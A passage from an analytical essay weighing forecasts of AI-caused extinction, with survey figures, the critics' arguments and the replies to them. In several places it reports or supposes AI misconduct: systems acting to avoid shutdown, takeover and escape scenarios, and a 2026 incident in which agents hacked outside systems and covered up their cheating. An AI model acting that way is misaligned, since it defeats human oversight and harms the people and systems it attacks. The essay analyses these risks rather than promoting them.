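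The table is simplified, because progress could also fall between slow and rapid. Suppose this middle world has a 50% probability and a catastrophe risk of 0.3% by 2030 (an invented figure), and LEAP's slow and rapid worlds have a 25% probability each. The total risk is then 0.42% instead of 0.31%. It stays below 1% however the probability is divided among the three worlds, as long as the middle world is less dangerous than the rapid one.

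Combining median inputs also does not necessarily give the median overall risk. For example, three forecasters might all put the risk with slow progress at 0.08%. The first gives rapid progress a probability of 80% and puts the risk in that case at 0.1%, the second gives 10% and 1%, and the third gives 30% and 20%. Their overall risks are then about 0.10%, 0.17% and 6.1%, with a median of 0.17%. Putting the median probability (30%) and the median risk with rapid progress (1%) into the formula gives 0.36%, about twice as high. The average of the three overall risks is 2.1%, almost all of it due to the third forecaster.

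Anyone taking *p* from a survey also needs to know exactly what the organisers asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* and the report it introduced both needed revision because of an error over a question with a "metaprediction" framing. In such a question, forecasters predict what other people will judge to have happened, which is not the same as giving their own probability that it will happen.

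### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected separate forecasts of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields, who forecast a range of threats to humanity. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their numbers. The Institute offered prizes for good arguments. The median forecasts for AI in this table come from Hadshar's account, written with the Institute, and the experts are the 30 or so who specialised in AI.

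| AI-caused outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2030 is one in a million, and the AI experts' is one in 5,000, which is 200 times as high. For extinction by 2100, the experts' median is only about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Press reports sometimes give one group's answer as the result of the whole tournament. For example, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's probability of extinction from AI this century as about 3%, which was the AI experts' median.

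The tournament also gives a rough idea of how much of LEAP's catastrophe risk might be extinction risk. The tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction at about 6% of the probability of catastrophe by 2030, and 25% of it by 2100. If the same proportions held in LEAP's rapid world, the 1% catastrophe risk by 2030 would include an extinction risk of about 0.06%, and the 10% catastrophe risk by 2100 would include one of 2.5%. These estimates are crude because the 2022 experts were different people from LEAP's and the proportions are ratios of two medians, but they show that a near-term extinction forecast can be far lower than a near-term catastrophe forecast.

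Skeptical forecasters doubted both that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and that it could kill everyone if it did. Some argued that killing everyone would be logistically difficult because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to find them. Others expected people to keep AI out of critical systems because handing over control would look dangerous. Less skeptical forecasters argued that people would hand over control anyway for the sake of efficiency, that AI systems might act first to prevent humans from shutting them down, and that an attack might need to succeed only once.

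After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among roughly 20 AI experts. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance, so any of them who came to expect it soon would have good reason to raise the 0.225% estimate at least fourfold. The increase could be larger if AGI arrived by 2030, because there would be more time for it to cause extinction before 2100. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, was 3%. Doubts about timing therefore explain only part of their low estimates, since most of them thought humanity would very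 probably survive AGI.

The Institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for questions beyond 2030 it used a method called reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and was scored on the accuracy of those predictions. The best scorers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had 0.24%, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. This would support the lower estimates if people who predict their colleagues well also predict the distant future well, but there is little evidence that they do. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known and talked to for years.

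There is little evidence that superforecasters' skill on short-range political and economic questions carries over to long-range questions about technology. Some of the tournament's questions about AI progress now have answers, which can be used to check how well participants judged its pace, but no comparable evidence is yet available for their extinction forecasts. More discussion did not reliably bring people closer to agreement either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a study of 22 people who disagreed about that risk, the concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

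The Institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity. Despite their low probability estimates, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

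### What AI researchers answer

Katja Grace, whose counterarguments to the case for catastrophe came up earlier, has led four surveys of AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts. For the October 2023 survey, the group wrote to every author it could reach from six leading publication venues, around 20,000 people, and reported 2,778 participants, about 15% of those contacted.

The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers are hard to compare with the tournament's because the question combines extinction with a permanent loss of power and sets no deadline. A researcher who expects people to survive under AI rule could give a high probability, and an answer of 10% could come from someone who puts extinction in the next ten years at almost zero.

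AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method describes three versions of the question, which AI Impacts assigned to respondents at random. One version asked only about the next hundred years. In 2023, the median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%, so the deadline made surprisingly little difference. Either the researchers placed nearly all the danger within a century, or many chose a number that felt suitably small without thinking much about the period.

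AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, says that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 answers (about 10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the version without a deadline was 10%, up from 5%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

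Opinion may have changed only a little, even though the median doubled. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 10% or more passes one half. In 2023 that share was already between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording. The mean for the version of the question without a deadline rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The reported estimate depends more on whether it is a mean or a median than on the year of the survey. Suppose nine people answer 5% and one answers 90%. The median is 5% and the mean is 13.5%. Researchers' answers are similarly skewed. In 2023, the middle 90% of answers to the version of the question without a deadline ranged from 0% to 70%, and a minority of very high estimates pulled the mean to more than three times the median. A headline that AI researchers see an 18% chance of extinction or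 disempowerment is accurate about the 2024 mean, but the median was about half that.

Wording can matter even more, though it had little effect on the extinction question. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when all occupations would be fully automatable, the even-odds date was 2098, 56 years later, though the two events sound almost the same. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the extinction questions are framed, and researchers whose answers about timing vary this much with wording may well be sensitive to framing on other subjects.

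Worried specialists cannot explain the headline result, although many people suspect they were more likely to take part. AI Impacts did not mention risk in its invitation, and about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. People who said they had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. But many answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject, which is a weakness of the survey. AI Impacts itself calls the numbers rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. Some critics go further and deny that such probabilities have any sound basis.

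The 2024 survey also under-represents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues. This could skew the results in either direction, because company researchers see unreleased models but may also share their employers' outlook. Respondents answered more than a year before the incidents of 2026.

Researchers who think a terrible outcome is possible do not necessarily expect it or consider it their main concern. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms humans were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which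 only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

### Newer polls with wider questions

Two newer polls gave more alarming results for the next five years, but neither asked about extinction. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, letting them revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasoning. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. LEAP's median expert gave at most a 1% chance to a catastrophe by 2030. The two results are compatible because a dangerous capability can exist without anyone using it, and an event that killed eight million people would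 be a hundred times too small to meet LEAP's definition.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly two-thirds thought it plausible that AI could become a major threat to humanity within five years. More than four in ten gave an AI-caused catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 51% gave at least 10%, so the poll shows no sign of a sudden rise in alarm among researchers. But the questions differed, and even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the poll is better evidence against a dramatic change than against a moderate one.

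### The same question put to language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question that sets no deadline (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). He ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. At default settings, the models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When he asked for the most likely cause, 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI.

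The models' answers may fall in a narrow range because the models learn from much the same human writing, including published surveys on this question. They referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. A model trained on text in which 10% is a common answer would probably give that answer whether the true risk were high or negligible. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and 241 models repeating the answer provide little more evidence than one would.

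Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. That could mean that more capable models assess the danger more accurately, or it could reflect differences in their training. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. As a better test, Kauk suggests withholding the published estimates from a model's training data and seeing whether it still gives a similar number.

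## The critics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thinks AI systems lack much of what they would need to kill everyone, and will for some time. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the world, perhaps as much as electricity did, but they think nobody has the evidence to put a probability on extinction. A sudden leap in AI's abilities would weaken Marcus's position but barely affect theirs.

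### What present systems lack

In September 2026, two days after Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about that particular scenario. His claims, there and elsewhere, fall under three subjects:

| Marcus's claim | Subject | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
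| AI will not take over most people's jobs soon | Reliability | AI doing whole jobs for months without employers having to bring people back |
| Language models are the wrong design for general, trustworthy intelligence | Architecture | A language model reaching general intelligence with nothing added but data and computing power |
| No AI system is trying to take over the world, or will be soon | Extinction | A system seeking control over people for ends of its own |
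| Nobody has explained how a superintelligence would kill every last person | Extinction | A detailed route that specialists in war, disease and logistics cannot fault |

Futurism's *AI Expert Says It's Time to Stop Freaking Out About AI* summarises an article by Marcus, who thinks companies often blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. He also thinks the layoffs that AI did cause tend not to last. For example, the finance company Klarna declared its customer service workers obsolete and changed course eleven months later.

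Poor reliability would also get in the way of a takeover, because a system would have to keep its plan hidden through a great many steps. Suppose a plan takes 500 steps, the system blunders in one step out of a hundred, and any blunder gives it away. Its chance of getting through is:

0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066

A single attempt would therefore succeed less than 1% of the time. If a hundred copies tried independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one succeeded, but around 99 would fail, and people could learn from each failure. If the AI made only one blunder in 10,000 steps, a single attempt would succeed about 95% of the time. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that unreliability protects people only while it lasts, and companies are working hard to remove it.

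Marcus was already criticizing the architecture in 2021, when he said in a Carnegie Council interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, that language models were "not actually the right solution" if the aim was general and trustworthy intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, has a similar complaint. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, argues for machines that learn how the world works largely by watching it, and that plan by predicting the results of their actions. He thinks a system that mainly predicts text doesn't do this well enough to reach human-level intelligence, however large it becomes.

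Both men could be right about that without making extinction much less likely. A speaker in a World Science Festival discussion argued that most of the progress of the last couple of years came from the "harness", the ordinary code that companies put around a language model, such as loops and tools for running programs. The speaker took this as proof that scaling up language models had failed. It may have failed, but a language model inside a good harness can still hack a company. The argument for extinction requires a system that works, regardless of which school of AI research produced its parts. The claim about architecture would be more reassuring if it meant that progress must soon stop until someone finds a new idea. That would affect timelines, though a decade would give a rich industry a long time to look for one.

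### Motive and method

Marcus grants that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he does not believe that any machine is trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". Even if one were superintelligent and hostile, he says, someone would still have to explain how that leads to the death of every human, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He calls Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt so far, but finds the part on how AI might kill everyone weak and unconvincing. He also thinks that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know very little about war.

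In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave humans and other animals an instinct for survival, and competition within social groups made some of them want to dominate. AI did not evolve this way, so they saw no reason for it to have acquired the same drives.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to be jealous or proud, but a much weaker one to Carlsmith, whose argument relies on the usefulness of power and not on instinct. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard examples of goals that help with almost any task, including staying in operation and gaining resources. An AI that ceases to exist cannot finish its task, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it does not fear death.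 Neither evolution nor the logic of planning settles whether real systems behave this way, but experiments can investigate it.

People who fear extinction often compare predicting how AI would kill everyone to predicting the moves in a chess game. A beginner can predict that a grandmaster will beat him without knowing which moves she will play. If he could predict her moves, he would be as good as she is. By the same reasoning, they argue, nobody should expect to know in detail how a superintelligence would defeat humanity.

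The chess comparison answers part of Marcus's challenge, because it gives a fair reason not to demand the exact plan. But confidence in the grandmaster comes from thousands of games between strong and weak players, and humanity has no such record against superintelligent machines. Chess also has simple rules and both players see the whole board, while in war both sides act on poor information and wait for supplies. Most importantly, the comparison would support a forecast that AI takes control, but Marcus is asking why everyone dies, including people on remote islands who are no threat. A forecast of extinction needs a further argument, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a superintelligence would use up what people need to live.

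### The forecasts are about later systems

The best reply to Marcus is that the people he criticises agree with him about current AI. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger put the probability of extinction within the next decade above 10%, then said that the risk from current models was low. He was worried about systems that do not exist yet, so a critic who wants to answer him has to explain what those systems will still lack in 2036, and why.

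Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, thinks that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extended from animals to people to machines. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can only learn about the world through observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* writers, replied in October 2026 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. At some point, he argues, the series will pass human intelligence, and his argument requires only this. He adds that at each stage since 2019, Pinker seems to have thought further improvement implausible.

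A critic whose doubts have repeatedly proved wrong should be less sure of the next one. But "at some point" could mean 2028 or 2060, and Marcus already agrees that superintelligence will probably come. Pinker's remark about experiments is relevant to the date. If a system can design a new drug or weapon in an afternoon but needs months of laboratory work to find out whether it works, what it can do will lag behind its intelligence. Marcus and Hubinger therefore disagree largely about the next ten years. The speed at which models' faults have been disappearing is better evidence on that question than the existence of faults today, which cannot settle it.

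### The harms these critics accept

Marcus expects AI to cause loss of human life and thinks the White House leaves infrastructure vulnerable by letting AI companies police themselves, Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. In his reply to Coxon, he called the growing power of the leading companies highly dangerous. In 2023 he described a scenario in which someone uses AI to manipulate financial markets, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and the dispute escalates to nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he added, according to Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*.

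Consistent with this view, Marcus signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development but not the May 2023 statement on extinction, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). In 2026, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quoted him as saying that Coxon's account of how people at the leading companies think was disconcerting and plausible. He still thought that Coxon was wrong about the timing and was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon.

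Marcus also believes that talk of extinction has made matters worse, writing that investors put in billions more every time someone says AI will kill us all. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) similarly complains that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption invites people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

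Swoboda and colleagues examined this argument step by step and found little support for it. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Politicians also continued to address present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Searches for AI ethics, and funding for groups working on it, held steady or grew. One of the paper's contributors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper is not from a neutral source. Its evidence also predates the alarm of September 2026, when politicians rushed to propose new laws, and attention may have shifted since.

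Employees' warnings make poor advertising. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that such warnings invite hearings and pauses just when the companies need growth to justify their valuations. But even if Marcus and Lennard were right about the effects of the warnings, they would have shown only that talking about extinction is harmful. The effects of a forecast, whether distraction or good laws, don't show whether it is true.

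### Probabilities without a method

In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay called *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, subtitled "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". They looked for a sound way to estimate the probability of extinction from AI and found none.

The most familiar way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash because it has records of many comparable drivers. No such set of cases exists for species that build machines cleverer than themselves. A second way is to calculate from a tested theory, as astronomers do when they use an asteroid's orbit to work out whether it might hit the Earth. Nobody has a tested theory of what a superintelligence would do.

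That leaves personal judgement, which can be worth a lot when the person has a record. If a weather forecaster says "10% chance of rain" on 300 days, anyone can check whether it rained on about 30 of them. Extinction can happen only once, and no one would be left to mark the forecasts. Survival is a poor test too. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within ten years a 10% probability and another gives it 0.1%. If humanity is still here in ten years, the likelihood ratio in favour of the second is:

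0.999 ÷ 0.90 = 1.11

A decade without extinction would barely separate two people who disagreed a hundredfold.

Others made the same complaint after Hubinger's post. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, thinks the number misleads the public. Most people who hear "10%" from the head of an alignment team will take it for an expert estimate, yet no field has any record of predicting such an event. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues from the disagreement among forecasters. *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (Irish Times, 2026) quotes her as writing that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". Nine expert forecasters in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity at 30.5%, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction at 0.38%. Some of that gap comes from the questions,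 since the nine forecast a wider outcome up to 2200 and the superforecasters stopped at 2100, but Véliz is surely right that much of it remains. She nevertheless thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is itself a judgement about the probability.

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND, goes further, calling the forecasts "prophecies". In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he says every forecast depends on critical, untestable assumptions about how extinction would happen. That is true of the last steps in the forecasts, but events can prove Kokotajlo wrong about when AI will take over AI research.

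Some critics also question whose judgement should count. Marcus thinks that staff at AI companies have little expertise in how the world works outside their technical field. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that interviewers greet insiders with awe and label everyone else "sceptics". The objection is partly fair, because training language models gives a person no special knowledge of pandemics or military supply lines. But a forecast also requires knowledge of superintelligence, which weapons specialists lack. Few people have both kinds of expertise, which is a reason to distrust very low estimates as well as high ones.

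### What past alarms can teach

In November 2026, Breakthrough Journal published an essay by two writers who had spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental catastrophe. They claim no expertise in AI, but they are used to checking the assumptions and mathematics behind seemingly precise claims about catastrophe. In their experience, new risks usually turn out to be much like old ones, and the useful remedies are less sweeping than either people alarmed by the risks or their opponents expect.

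They apply this to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems and covered up their cheating, but they see little sign of independent will in this. Training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught, and the agents were then given impossible tasks and huge computing budgets in a badly secured test environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. They also call the concept of misalignment incoherent, because people say a model is misaligned both when it obeys an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys and hacks a website to find an answer.

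Loose usage does cause that confusion, but a definition based on the developers' intentions removes it. Under that definition, a model that helps a terrorist because it does whatever its user asks may be a case of misuse, and a model that hacks to get an answer against instructions may be a case of misalignment. The explanation of the Hugging Face attack is harder to find reassuring, because knowing where a behaviour came from helps only if developers can then remove it. Training that rewards undetected cheating is also close to what Christiano fears, and his argument doesn't require the machine to have a will of its own either.

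The comparison with environmental alarms is partly fair. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times essay, describes fears about climate, Covid and AI in which someone extrapolates a rising trend and calls the result the possible fate of humanity. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* is an earlier example that the essay does not mention. Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, but he extrapolated a trend without accounting for how people would respond, and new crops and trade helped prove him wrong. Forecasts that extrapolate directly from growing AI capability to human extinction deserve the same criticism.

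However, this record is hard to use as evidence about probability. Every forecast of human extinction by a date now past has failed, but nobody could have been around to observe a success, so that part of the record would look the same however dangerous the world had been. Forecasts of lesser disasters avoid this problem, but their record is mixed. Some were false alarms, while others, such as the warning about the ozone layer, led governments to act in time. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because if AI is so unlike anything before it that it has no reference class, then failed environmental forecasts are not its reference class either.

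The *Breakthrough* writers expect real dangers from what governments and criminals might do with AI. They object mainly to making extinction the standard, since an AI-enabled nuclear war would be unthinkable even if many people survived. The *Los Angeles Times* column similarly argues that people should worry about the humans and not the machines. Swoboda and colleagues discuss this as the "argument from human frailty". On this view, AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, so society can deal with those failings and has little need to study AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues accept that much of the danger comes from human failings. But they argue that if careless delegation to an AI system counts as a human failing, then nearly every technological disaster results from one, and the advice to reduce human failings becomes empty. Researchers would still have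 to study takeovers to find out which failings would let one happen.

### Deciding without a known probability

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that nobody can avoid assuming a probability, because governments have to decide what to do. Suppose a precaution costs $100 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, whatever that risk is. Value each of eight billion lives at $10 million. The precaution is worth its cost if the probability of extinction, *p*, satisfies:

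*p* × 0.10 × 8,000,000,000 × $10,000,000 > $100,000,000,000

This holds when *p* is above 0.00125%, or 1 in 80,000. A government that rejects the precaution as too expensive is acting as if the risk were smaller than that, or as if the precaution would not work, even if it has never written down a number.

The calculation supports Narayanan and Kapoor in another way. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, which is too low to justify the precaution. The AI experts' median was one in 5,000, sixteen times the probability needed to justify it. The policy therefore depends on which forecasters are believed, and nobody can show which are right. The assumption that the precaution removes a tenth of the risk is just as much a guess. Because the stakes are so large, almost any measure, including one that would do serious harm in other ways, passes the test once someone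 supplies a probability that isn't tiny.

A better answer is to look for policies that make sense across a wide range of probabilities. Protecting models from theft and requiring companies to report incidents would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible, because both also help against ordinary crime. But a ban on further development has large costs, and its main benefit depends on the disputed probability of extinction. People can therefore postpone the argument about probability for some decisions, but not for the most drastic ones.

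A second reply concerns the step from "nobody knows" to "nothing to worry about". Narayanan and Kapoor do not take that step, but readers of such arguments often do. If experts disagree widely, that is a reason to doubt all of them, including those who give low numbers. Someone who is 95% sure that the chance of extinction within ten years is 0.01%, and allows a 5% chance that Hubinger's 10% is correct, ends up with:

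0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.51%

That is about fifty times the number she favours. To stay near 0.01%, she would have to be almost certain that Hubinger is wrong, which is hard to justify on the basis of ignorance. Swoboda and colleagues draw a related conclusion from the wide disagreement about the danger between LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning. They argue that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally mistaken, which gives little reason to trust people to recognise and manage the risk.

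However, not knowing the probability does not justify a high estimate. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Hinton telling the BBC that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" and that 10% still seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". If nobody knows, 0.1% is not obviously less reasonable than 10%. The 5% weight in the calculation above was also a guess, and a weight of 0.1% would lower the total to about 0.02%. The reply is a good argument against confidently dismissing the risk, but it is compatible with any estimate from a small fraction of one percent upward.

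The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety research because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He thinks mathematicians' work on the problem would be worthwhile even if it reduced the probability of extinction only very slightly. No one can verify that it would reduce the probability at all. But research costs much less than a ban and may produce some of the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing, so someone could fully accept their criticism and still support the research.

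### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a larger argument about speed and control in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they class it with electricity and the internet rather than as a separate, highly autonomous species. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on that essay, Narayanan divides the spread of a technology into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters use the products, for example to build simple apps, and everyone else adapts later to what has become possible. Each stage has its own delays, and tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it will be useful. Electricity is the standard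 precedent. Factories took around forty years to gain much from it because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work.

In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that the effects of rising AI capability, good or bad, will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks. He also said that existential threats are a valid worry and that he was glad people were researching them.

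The distinction between capability and power is important to the extinction argument. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while power is the ability to change the world, which requires things like money, machinery, access to other computers and authority over people. A program that could manage a power grid perfectly has no power over the grid until an operator connects it. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can therefore keep dangerous AI in check by controlling what people allow it to do, even as its capability rises. If they are right, test scores are weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

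Weak models therefore do not confirm Narayanan and Kapoor's view, nor do strong models refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers who accepted their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. The thesis does include other kinds of predictions. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) expect leading benchmarks to saturate by 2028. They also expect that, until at least the end of 2029, AI will still fail at some routine real-world tasks and be unfit for work that demands very high assurance. AI running hospitals unsupervised in 2028 would show the forecast about high-assurance work to be wrong.

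The same work makes a large qualification, which is that AI behaves mostly like a normal tool *before* strong artificial general intelligence, if that ever arrives. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger theahura argues that the whole dispute now depends on this qualification. Theahura reasons that if AI can learn everything people do, including managing other AI systems, it will not need people to adopt and adapt it as electricity did. Theahura also suggests that companies can teach AI new tasks by paying people to record themselves doing them and training the next model on the recordings. That would work best for tasks that many people perform in front of a screen, and it is less clear that it would produce a system able to do what no person has done. But the proposal gives critics a specific mechanism to dispute, whereas before they often had only an upward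 trend.

### Inside the laboratory

Slow adoption also offers little protection if the danger begins inside an AI company. In *AI 2027*, the decisive events take place at OpenBrain before the public has heard of Agent-4. The company doesn't need to get a regulator's approval or persuade customers before using its own model for research, and its staff already know how to work with AI. Hospitals might take thirty years to reorganise around a new system that an AI laboratory can start using in a week.

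The *Breakthrough* writers unintentionally lend this reply some support. They are reassured that they found no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in models sold to the public with reasonable safeguards, and that the high-profile incidents all involved models in training or testing. But the argument for extinction is about models in training or testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and reached a real company before anyone had sold the system that carried it out.

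Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that being capable in a laboratory does not give a system power outside it. To kill everyone, a system would have to get out of the company's computers and gain control over physical things, and people could stop it at each stage. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints" argument and trace several versions of it. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether, if an AI tried to exterminate people, they would not notice and turn the computers off. Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, as people depend on plants for oxygen, and so would have reason to keep people alive until machines could run the entire economy.

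Swoboda and colleagues put little trust in the checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence because, by definition, such a system plans and persuades better than any human. It could get what it needs by making money on financial markets or impersonating people, so its dependence on humans might not give them control. Schmidt had also become worried about existential risk by 2023, though mostly about malicious use. Swoboda and colleagues' reply is sound if a superintelligence would have all these abilities at once, but it assumes this by definition, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject that definition. A system that was brilliant at research but mediocre at deceiving people might fail at the points where Schmidt expected it to. Richards and colleagues' point about chips and electricity also holds for some time in any scenario, and as long as a system needs people, it has a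 reason to keep them alive. In *AI 2027*, the machines kill people only after building their own factories.

Both sides have more faith in stopping before a dangerous AI is built. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was not to build one, which he calls a straightforward solution. Yudkowsky and Soares want the same. Coxon worried that a company would hesitate to slow down while its rivals could carry on.

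## Where the two sides locate their disagreement

In April and May 2023, two groups who disagreed sharply about AI risk, 22 people in all, spent eight weeks trying to find out why in a project run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and then look for evidence that would change someone's mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two groups came to understand each other quite well but still disagreed almost as much as before.

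### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

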